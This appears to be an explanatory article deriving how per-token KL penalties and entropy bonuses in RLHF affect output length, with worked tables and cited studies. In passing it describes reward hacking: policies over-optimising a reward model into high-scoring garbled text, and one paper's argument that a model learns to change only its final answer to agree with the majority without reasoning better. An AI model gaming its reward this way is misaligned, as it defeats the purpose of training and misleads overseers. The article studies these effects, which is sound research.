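# Per-token KL penalties and entropy bonuses in RLHF, and how they affect output length

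## What are the KL penalty and the entropy bonus?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the second model. The training signal often includes two more terms. The KL penalty penalizes the language model for drifting away from what it was before RLHF. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The entropy bonus rewards the language model for keeping probability spread over several possible continuations.

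In RLHF, an answer receives one score, after it is complete. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus can apply at every token (a word or piece of a word). Their totals therefore depend on how many tokens the model writes, so they may push it towards shorter or longer answers.

### Writing as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a learner in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For text, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $y_t$ is the next token. The new state is the old text plus that token. The language model in training is the *policy*, which gives each possible next token a probability, $\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$, in every state. A special end-of-sequence token, EOS, ends the episode. EOS is also an action with its own probability in every state, so the policy can stop at any step.

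*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes the standard version of this process, in which the finished answer receives a single score and all intermediate rewards are zero. In RLHF the score comes from the *reward model*, a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained theirs on pairs of summaries. The loss for a pair was $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the text to summarise, $y_w$ the summary a person preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The difference between two scores therefore represents the log odds that a person prefers one summary to the other. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point so that human-written reference summaries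 scored zero on average.

The reward model scores only complete answers. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reimplementation of the summarisation work, notes that the reward model's training loss uses only the output at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. An answer that reaches the token limit without an EOS token has no defined score, and the reimplementation assigns it −1.

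### From rewards to updates

The random choice of a token is not differentiable, so RLHF uses a *policy gradient*. The policy generates an answer, and the update then changes the log probability of each token in it in proportion to a weight. A positive weight makes the token more likely in that state, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Most differences between algorithms are in how they choose the weight.

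The answer's total reward would do, but it is noisy. A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, and Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show that those earlier rewards contribute exactly zero to the expected gradient. The reason is that next-token probabilities always sum to one: the gradient of the log probability, averaged over the tokens the policy might sample, is the gradient of the constant 1. Dropping the earlier rewards leaves the *return-to-go*,

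$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ and $T$ is the position of the last token. Reinforcement learning in other fields often shrinks distant rewards by a discount factor. RLHF normally leaves them at full size, because, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the thing to optimise is the whole answer and not the single token.

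By the same identity, we can also subtract from the weight any number that depends on the state but not on the next token, without changing the expected update. Such a number is called a *baseline*, and a good one is the average return the policy gets from that state. Return-to-go minus the baseline estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better this token turned out than the policy's average from the same state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in the early RLHF work, trains a separate value network to predict the return from each prefix and uses those predictions to estimate advantages.

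### The classic per-token reward

The KL penalty needs a frozen copy of the model, usually the one from just before reinforcement learning. This is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each token the policy has written, training compares the two models' log probabilities:

$$\ell_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t).$$

This is the *log-ratio*. It is positive where the policy finds the token likelier than the reference model does, and negative in the opposite case. With a coefficient $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty and $R(x,y)$ for the reward model's score, the classic reward is

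$$r_t = -\beta\,\ell_t \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad r_T = R(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_T.$$

According to *Back to Basics* (2024), only the EOS token receives the reward model's score, and every other token receives only the KL term. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* includes one logged summary from a real run, with a reward of 4.50 at EOS and only small per-token penalties before it. That run used typical settings of $\beta = 0.05$ and no discounting.

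Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the policy answers with four tokens, "It is Paris" and then EOS. The reward model gives the answer 2.0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table uses natural logarithms and rounds the log-ratios to two decimals.

| Token | Policy probability | Reference probability | Log-ratio | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.041 | 1.890 |
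| is | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 | +0.022 | 1.931 |
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 | −0.069 | 1.909 |
| EOS | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 2.0 − 0.022 = 1.978 | 1.978 |

The log-ratios sum to 1.10, the logarithm of 3, because the policy would write this exact answer with probability 0.096 and the reference model with probability 0.032. The return for the whole answer is 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.10 = 1.890, which is also the return-to-go at the first token. The return-to-go at a later token leaves out the penalties on earlier tokens, so the only penalty in the weight on EOS is its own, 0.022. If answers to this prompt usually return 1.5, the first token has an advantage of 0.39, and the update makes "It" more likely as an opening.

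*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this token-level view from a coarser completion-level view, in which the prompt is the only state, the entire answer is a single action, and the penalty is one number, here 0.110. The two views have the same objective when there is no discounting, but they differ in the weight each token gets.

### KL divergence and the sampled log-ratio

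The log-ratio and the KL divergence are easy to confuse, and much of what follows depends on keeping them apart. The KL divergence at a prefix looks at every token that could come next:

$$\mathrm{KL}(s_t) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)}.$$

The log-ratio uses only the probabilities of the token the policy sampled. In the earlier example, three continuations might be possible after "It". The policy gives "is" a probability of 0.40, "'s" 0.50 and "was" 0.10; the reference model gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The log-ratios are −0.22, +0.51 and −0.69. The policy samples a token with a negative log-ratio half the time, but the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio weighted by the policy's probabilities, is about +0.10.

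The KL is never negative. For any positive $u$, $\log u \le u - 1$. If we set $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ and average over the policy's probabilities, the left-hand side becomes minus the KL, and the right-hand side becomes the difference between two sums of probabilities, 1 − 1 = 0. So minus the KL is at most zero, and it equals zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. Intuitively, the KL is positive when the models differ because the policy samples most often the tokens whose probability it has raised.

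Both quantities add up over an answer. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio of the whole answer is the sum of the token log-ratios. Averaging each of these over the possible next tokens turns it into the KL at that prefix, which gives the equality Brown and colleagues use to connect their two views:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\right].$$

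The average runs over answers the policy itself writes, and $T$ varies from answer to answer, since EOS can come at any point.

Nobody computes the left-hand side directly, because that would require a sum over every possible answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the sample-based estimates used instead, including the plain log-ratio, which practitioners call K1. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), log-ratios in the reward add up to an estimate of the KL as long as the advantage is a linear function of the reward. Some algorithms put the KL estimate in the training loss instead, which changes the gradient.

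### Entropy

Entropy measures how undecided the policy is, with no reference model involved. At a prefix it is

$$H(s_t) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi(a \mid s_t).$$

The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. For the three continuations after "It", it is 0.94, against a maximum of 1.10. Its sampled counterpart is $-\log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$, the surprise of the token written. This is never negative, because no probability exceeds one, whereas the log-ratio can take either sign. An entropy bonus adds $\alpha$ times the entropy, or its sampled counterpart, at each token.

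The entropy of the whole answer, which is how undecided the policy is among complete answers, follows the same rule of addition as the KL:

$$H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(s_t)\right].$$

In the Paris example the four surprises are 0.51, 0.92, 0.22 and 0.69. They sum to 2.34, which is minus the logarithm of 0.096.

A KL penalty already has an entropy bonus inside it. Splitting the logarithm gives

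$$-\beta\,\ell_t = \beta\,\big(-\log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\big) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t),$$

an entropy bonus with $\alpha = \beta$ plus a charge for every token in proportion to how unlikely the reference model finds it. Over the example answer, before multiplying by $\beta$, the bonus is +2.34 and the charge −3.44, and the difference is the −1.10 from before. If the reference model gave all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary equal probability, the KL at a prefix would be $\log V - H(s_t)$, and penalising it would amount to an entropy bonus with a constant charge of $\beta \log V$ per token. Brown and colleagues accordingly treat KL-regularised learning as a generalisation of the older entropy-regularised kind.

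### Where the penalty came from

The idea came to sequence models from KL control, a method in control theory where a controller maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from some prior behaviour. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied this to recurrent networks that generated melodies and molecules. They trained a network on data, froze a copy, and then improved the network with hand-written rewards such as rules of music theory. At each step the objective added the frozen copy's log probability for the chosen token and subtracted the trained network's own, which is minus the log-ratio. They wanted the network to keep most of what it had learned from data because they thought no hand-written reward could be fully trusted. They also tried a simpler variant that used only the frozen copy's log probability. Its optimal policy is deterministic, always choosing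 the single best token, because it lacks the subtracted term, which supplies the entropy that keeps the output varied.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) extended the penalty to large pretrained language models and to rewards learned from human judgments. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on the reward model's score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole answer. They used the penalty because it acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

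Choosing $\beta$ was difficult because runs with the same value but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target KL for some experiments and used a controller to move the KL towards it, changing $\beta$ by at most 2% per step. In the style tasks the policy always wrote 24 tokens, so every answer had the same number of penalty terms. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, an episode ended when the policy produced EOS, so the number of penalty terms could vary. They kept the formula and two of the reasons for using it, which were to encourage exploration and to keep outputs close to what the reward model had seen in training.

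InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI built from GPT-3, made the recipe standard. Its paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), says that it added "a per-token KL penalty" to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. A reward model approximates human preferences and is reliable near the text it was trained on, but a policy that trains against it for long enough will find text that scores well and reads badly. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, two 1-billion-parameter runs reached a KL of about 50 and 85 and earned higher total reward than the other runs, even with the penalty included. But a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and inspection found whole sentences run together without spaces. Both runs had a KL penalty, so including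 one doesn't guarantee good text; $\beta$ has to suit the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that, compared with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, a 70-billion-parameter one made training less sensitive to $\beta$ and allowed it to work well at lower values.

According to Lambert, a KL penalty against a reference model is still the most common regulariser in RLHF as of 2026. It is less common in training reasoning models, where a program checks the answer and there is no learned reward model to exploit. Many of those set-ups omit the penalty.

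## Does a KL penalty on every token favour short answers?

The argument that it does starts from the fact that EOS ends the episode, so the policy receives no rewards after it. At a point where the answer could reasonably end, stopping earns the reward model's score for the current answer, minus the penalty on EOS. Continuing earns the score for a longer answer, minus the penalties on all the tokens still to come. If the two scores are equal, the better choice depends only on the per-token rewards. Negative rewards favour stopping, because EOS avoids the rest of them, and positive rewards favour continuing, because every new token adds another.

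### Reward sign and episode length in earlier reinforcement learning

Researchers encountered this effect before RLHF, in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward at each step depends on $D$. Two common choices of reward are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive. Both rise with $D$, but they can teach different behaviour because their signs differ.

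*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the sign of the reward matters when episodes can vary in length. The usual set-up implicitly gives zero reward for all the time after an episode ends. Zero is the worst an agent can get if the reward is always positive, and the best it can get if the reward is always negative.

Their illustration has three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step back earns about zero because the expert never takes it, but the detour collects the reward for the first step twice. With their numbers (0.30 for the first step, 0.48 for the last and a discount factor of 0.99), the expert's route returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06.

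Kostrikov and colleagues also measured the effect in training. In one test they used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. They left the discriminator untrained, so it output 0.5 for every input and the agent received the same positive reward at every step. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's performance without any demonstrations, because staying upright kept the episode going. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish as quickly as possible, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations.

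Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, called the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and tested them in five small grid worlds. Under the positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in every world, and agents almost never completed the task. Agents given a constant negative reward, which contains no information about the expert, succeeded every time in an empty room where only the goal ends the episode. In a room with four doors, where opening any door ends the episode but only the red one counts as success, they tended to head for the nearest door and succeeded 38% of the time.

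Text generation looks more like the room with four doors, because the policy can emit EOS after any prefix, but only some prefixes are finished answers.

Rewards that can take either sign, such as $\log D - \log(1-D)$, are closer to the KL penalty, and the evidence on them is mixed. With an ideal discriminator, this reward equals the log of how much more often the expert takes the step than the agent does, which has the same form as minus the log-ratio. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that it starts out negative on average, because an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, and that agents commonly learn to finish early. But in the grid worlds of Jena and colleagues, the same reward had the highest success rates, between 91% and 100%. A reward that can take either sign can therefore still favour shorter or longer episodes. Its average along the agent's own path also matters, and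 that average can change during training.

### The expected cost of another token

A sampled log-ratio can be negative, so a particular token can earn a small positive reward under the KL penalty. But the KL at a prefix is never negative, so the expected reward from the penalty, $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t)$, is at most zero. Each further token therefore seems to lower the expected total reward, which makes the KL penalty look like a length penalty.

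*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that deliberately penalising every step can create a bad local optimum, in which the model ends its answer early to limit the total penalty and leaves the problem unsolved. That argument concerns a fixed penalty per step, whereas the KL penalty varies. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) discusses the KL penalty itself. It argues that when the score comes only at the end, the estimated value of an early token mainly reflects the sum of future KL penalties, especially when many tokens remain. This effect depends partly on discounting, which shrinks a distant score. RLHF usually doesn't use discounting, so the final score counts in full at the first token.

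The simple version of the argument also leaves out the penalty for emitting EOS. Suppose the reference model gives EOS a probability of 0.001 at some prefix, perhaps mid-sentence. A policy that always stops there has a log-ratio of $\log(1/0.001)$, or 6.9 nats (units of information using natural logarithms). If continuing adds 0.01 nats per token, stopping has to avoid about 690 tokens before it reduces the total penalty. At the end of a paragraph, where the reference might give EOS a probability of 0.3, the log-ratio is 1.2 nats and the break-even point is 120 tokens.

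So the penalty discourages drifting while the answer continues, and it also discourages stopping where the reference model would have continued. The balance between them depends on the whole distribution over answers. (When there is no score to earn, as in some forms of distillation, a student that cannot match its teacher may find that an empty answer is cheapest.)

### The best possible policy

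With the penalty in the reward, RLHF tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Suppose for the moment that the policy could be any distribution over answers at all. Then the best one has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

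The optimum multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score, and $Z$ makes the results sum to one. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), this is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, which the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence.

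Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof, which assumes that scores have an upper limit and that the reference gives every answer some probability. Take any policy $\pi$ and write out its KL divergence from $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \log Z + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R].$$

The last two terms are $-J(\pi)/\beta$, so

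$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means getting as close as possible to $\pi^*$.

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the total log-ratio of an answer at the optimum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

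The number of tokens does not appear on the right-hand side. Two answers with the same score have the same total log-ratio, even if one is ten times as long. If we multiply by $\beta$ and rearrange, $R$ minus the whole penalty equals $\beta \log Z$ for every answer to the prompt. Once the policy reaches the optimum, every answer therefore has the same penalised return, so a shorter one has no advantage.

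Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, one plain and one polite at each of two lengths, 100 and 200 tokens. The reference model produces each length half the time, and at either length its answer is polite 20% of the time. The reward model scores polite answers 1 and plain ones 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Optimal probability | Total log-ratio | Score minus penalty |
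|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, plain | 0.40 | 0 | 0.176 | −0.82 | 0.41 |
| 100 tokens, polite | 0.10 | 1 | 0.324 | 1.18 | 0.41 |
| 200 tokens, plain | 0.40 | 0 | 0.176 | −0.82 | 0.41 |
| 200 tokens, polite | 0.10 | 1 | 0.324 | 1.18 | 0.41 |

The optimal policy is polite 65% of the time and still picks each length half the time. The average log-ratio is 0.47 nats for both lengths. The KL at each prefix is always non-negative, but the long answers have half as much KL per token.

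Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show where in an answer the log-ratio appears. They work with the value of a prefix, $V(s)$, which is the best achievable future reward after the penalty. When the only other reward is a final score, it works out as

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big],$$

where the average is over the ways the reference model would complete the prefix. For every token before EOS, the optimal log-ratio satisfies

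$$\beta\,\ell_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A token has a nonzero log-ratio only if it changes how well the answer is likely to score. For example, if the score depends only on politeness and the first word settles whether the answer will be polite, the whole log-ratio falls on that word and every later token has a log-ratio of zero. When we add up the log-ratios, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final score minus the value of the prompt, $\beta\log Z$.

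The same reasoning settles the stopping decision. At the optimum,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{EOS} \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{EOS} \mid s)} = \frac{R(x,y) - V(s)}{\beta},$$

where $y$ is the answer that EOS would complete. The policy stops more often than the reference if the finished answer would score above $V(s)$, and less often if it would score below. When every continuation scores the same as stopping, $V(s)$ equals that score and the probability of EOS doesn't change. The value already includes the expected cost of future penalties, and at the optimum these give no reason of their own to stop.

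Training aims at this optimum when the log-ratio is in the reward. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive the gradient of $J$, in which the weight on each sampled answer is its score minus $\beta$ times its log-ratio. Shah and colleagues show that putting K1 in the reward gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient when the policy trains on its own fresh samples. At $\pi^*$ all the weights are equal, so the expected update is zero. But practical algorithms don't follow this gradient exactly. PPO and its relatives optimise surrogates that only approximate the objective (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

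### Length at the optimum

To get the probability that the optimal policy writes exactly $n$ tokens, add up $\pi^*$ over all answers of that length:

$$P^*(T=n) = P_{\text{ref}}(T=n)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid T=n\big]}{Z}.$$

The optimum takes the reference model's length distribution and reweights each length by how well the reference's answers of that length score. If the score is independent of length among the reference's answers, the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ is the same at every length. It then equals $Z$, the fraction is 1, and

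$$P^*(T=n) = P_{\text{ref}}(T=n).$$

This derivation holds for any positive $\beta$. A stronger penalty moves the policy closer to the reference in other respects, but in this case the length distribution already matches the reference's and doesn't change.

Independence between score and length is a stronger condition than equal average scores. Suppose short answers always score 1, while long ones score 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both lengths average 1, but with $\beta = 0.5$ the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ is 7.4 for short answers and 27.8 for long ones. If the reference policy picks each length half the time, the optimal policy writes a long answer 79% of the time, because only long answers can score 2. If the scores of short answers varied instead, the optimal policy would favour short answers.

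Dymetman proves that when correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones score 0, $\pi^*$ approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers as $\beta$ goes to zero, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference writes short and long answers equally often, and 60% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones are correct, then a third of its correct answers are long. In this limit, the optimal policy therefore writes long answers a third of the time, down from half. Its outputs get shorter because the reference's short answers are more often correct, not because the KL penalty favours short answers.

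Dymetman's formulas also cap the total drift at $-\log A$ nats, where $A$ is the fraction of the reference's answers that are correct. The drift reaches this cap when the policy is the reference restricted to its correct answers. If the reference is right 10% of the time, perfect accuracy requires 2.3 nats of drift, which is 0.023 nats per token over 100 tokens and 0.0023 over 1,000. For a given accuracy, the ideal policy drifts less per token when answers are longer.

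### When drift per token stays fixed

A real policy cannot set the probability of each answer separately, because one set of parameters produces every next-token distribution. An update that makes the opening friendlier may also change word choice 300 tokens later, where the change has no effect on the score. Korbak and colleagues point out that a parametric language model may not be able to represent the optimal distribution.

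Dymetman demonstrates the consequences with a model small enough to calculate exactly. Answers are three tokens long, and they are correct when the last token repeats the first. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first token directly when choosing the third. The unrestricted optimum at low $\beta$ would spread its probability over nine correct answers. At $\beta = 0.2$, the restricted policy put 97% of its probability on the three answers that repeat a single token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on one of them. The example shows that a restricted policy can lose the reference's balance among answers that score equally well, but it cannot show a length effect because all the answers have the same length.

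A per-token KL penalty matters for length when the policy's drift from the reference model does not shrink per token as answers get longer. Consider a reference model that writes 100 or 200 tokens with equal probability. Training gives the policy a new style that raises the score by the same amount at both lengths and adds 0.01 nats of KL per token. The style therefore adds 1 nat to a 100-token answer and 2 nats to a 200-token answer. Training can still change how often the policy writes each length.

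Let $p$ be the probability of the long answer. The total KL is

$$\underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.5}}_{\text{changing the mix of lengths}} + \underbrace{(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot 2}_{\text{style}}.$$

The scores are equal, so the best $p$ minimises this sum. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1$, so $p = 1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. The extra nat cuts the long answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.27.

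The policy still writes some long answers, because writing them less often than the reference does is also drift. At $p = 0.27$, the log-ratio is −0.62 for choosing the long answer and +0.38 for choosing the short one. Adding the average style penalty, which is 2 for long answers and 1 for short ones, gives 1.38 for both. The two lengths therefore have the same penalised return, as they do at the ideal optimum.

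The coefficient $\beta$ cancels because it multiplies both parts of the KL and the scores do not differ. It still has an indirect effect, because a lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference to increase its score, which may increase the drift per token. In this example, weakening the penalty could therefore strengthen the preference for short answers.

The size of the effect depends on the drift per token times the difference in length:

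| Drift per token (nats) | Extra cost of 100 more tokens (nats) | Probability of the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.01 |

With more than two lengths, the same calculation multiplies the reference's probability of length $n$ by $e^{-dn}$, where $d$ is the drift per token, and rescales. How far the average falls depends on how much the reference's lengths vary. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a drift of 0.01 nats per token lowers the average by $0.01 \times 50^2 = 25$ tokens. If the reference stops with the same probability at every token and averages 200 tokens, the same drift lowers the average to about 67. If the reference always writes exactly 200 tokens, the average stays at 200, because any other length would incur a large KL penalty.

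Fixed drift can come from shared parameters, but it can also come from a reward that requires a change at every token. Suppose the reference writes each token in the desired style with probability 0.99, independently, and an answer scores only if all its tokens are in that style. Then 37% of the reference's 100-token answers score, and 13% of its 200-token answers do. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the unrestricted optimum keeps only the answers that score, and 27% of them are long. This is the same result as before, but without any limitation of the policy. It also agrees with the formula for $P^*$, because the score depends on length under the reference, even though the trained policy scores equally well at both lengths.

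The stopping argument and the closed-form optimum are therefore compatible. At the ideal optimum, the penalty keeps the length distribution the same as the reference model's unless score is related to length. The penalty favours short answers when the drift per token cannot shrink as answers grow, either because the reward requires a change at every token or because the policy cannot confine the change to the tokens that affect the reward. These mathematical results describe optimal policies, and a policy still in training may be some way from either optimum.

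### Measured drift along an answer

Measurements can show how close real models come to fixed drift. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The team took the trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and trained models' next-token distributions at every position. This divergence is a symmetric measure related to the KL, and it cannot exceed $\log 2$.

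Most positions had hardly changed. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions in a model trained with DAPO, a method without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% in a model trained with SimpleRL, a more constrained method. The methods differ in other ways, including how they clip updates, so the KL penalty may not explain the gap. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed a much larger share of positions.

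Within an answer, the drift was on average highest near the beginning, lower through the middle, and slightly higher again towards the end, where the team links it to answer formatting and the decision to stop. Individual answers varied a lot, with isolated spikes throughout.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found a similar decline in a chat model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They estimated the KL from the reference model at each position in answers to instructions from two general datasets, sampling 1,000 tokens per position. The KL was high over the first tokens and fell considerably as the answer went on.

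In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues had the DPO model write the first tokens and the reference model write the rest. This gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than blending the two models at every token. Some of the blend's drift from the reference model on later tokens therefore seems to have increased KL without a matching increase in reward, as one would expect from a policy that cannot limit its changes to the tokens that most affect reward.

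Both sets of measurements are evidence against uniform drift. Drift concentrated in the opening weakens the length effect, because short and long answers both have an opening and differ only in the drift on the additional tokens. Suppose the policy in the earlier example drifts by 1 nat over the first 50 tokens and by 0.001 nats per token after that. The 200-token answer then accumulates only 0.1 nats more than the 100-token one, and its probability is 0.48 instead of 0.27. But 0.001 nats per token still matters for reasoning models, because it adds up to 4 nats between an answer of 1,000 tokens and one of 5,000, enough to reduce the longer answer's probability from 50% to about 2%.

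The measurements don't determine $d$ for a particular RLHF run, because Jensen–Shannon divergences do not convert directly into nats of KL and DPO does not train with a per-token penalty. *Sparse but Critical* also reports each token's position relative to the answer's length, so its averages mix answers of different lengths and don't show whether longer answers drift less per token.

A policy may also limit the accumulated penalty by changing where it deviates from the reference model, instead of shortening its answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training in which the reward depends on agreeing with the majority of the model's own final answers. It uses K3, a per-token KL estimate that is never negative, so every deviation adds to the total penalty. Changing the reasoning would incur the penalty at many positions, whereas changing only the final answer incurs it at a few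 and earns the same reward. The paper concludes that the penalty favours concentrating the change on the final answer. This is a theoretical argument, and the behaviour it predicts is harmful, since the model learns to agree on an answer without reasoning any better. Length would have little effect on the penalty, however, because a change confined to the last few tokens incurs about the same penalty after 5,000 tokens of reasoning as after 500.

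It is hard to tell from the output lengths of RLHF runs whether a KL penalty shortens answers by penalising every additional token or by keeping the model close to a reference that writes shorter answers. Either mechanism would produce the result in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), where a higher KL coefficient was among the changes that made outputs shorter than standard PPO's, though still longer than the starting model's.

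## Does an entropy bonus favour long answers?

An entropy bonus favours long answers very strongly if the policy gets credit, when it chooses a token, for the entropy of later tokens. Unlike the KL penalty, the bonus never subtracts reward at a sampled token, so by the stopping argument it should favour longer answers. The usual PPO entropy bonus gives no credit for later entropy, and it can make answers longer or shorter.

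### Entropy of the whole answer

Suppose training maximises the score plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of the whole answer, $\mathbb{E}[R] + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid x))$. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,e^{R(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

The optimal policy under an entropy bonus is the same as under a KL penalty, but with the reference probability removed. If every answer has the same score, every string of tokens is equally likely, including meaningless ones, and most strings are long.

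A small example shows the effect. Suppose the vocabulary has only two content tokens and EOS, and an answer can have at most three content tokens. There are then 15 possible answers.

| Content tokens | Possible answers | Probability when whole-answer entropy is highest | Probability when entropy is highest at each prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/15 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/15 | 2/9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/15 | 4/27 |
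| 3 | 8 | 8/15 | 8/27 |

The third column shows the best policy for the whole-answer bonus. More than half of its answers have the maximum length, and the average length is 2.27 content tokens. The policy stops with probability 1/15 at the start, 1/7 after one token and 1/3 after two.

The last column shows a policy that gives EOS and the two content tokens equal probability whenever it has a choice. This policy has more entropy at the first token than the whole-answer optimum, 1.10 nats against 0.89, but it often stops early, so later tokens add less entropy. Its total is 2.32 nats, compared with $\log 15$, or 2.71, for the optimum. Its answers average only 1.41 content tokens.

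With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, only about one in 150,000 possible strings is shorter than the maximum length. Without a maximum, there is no best policy, because longer answers can always add entropy.

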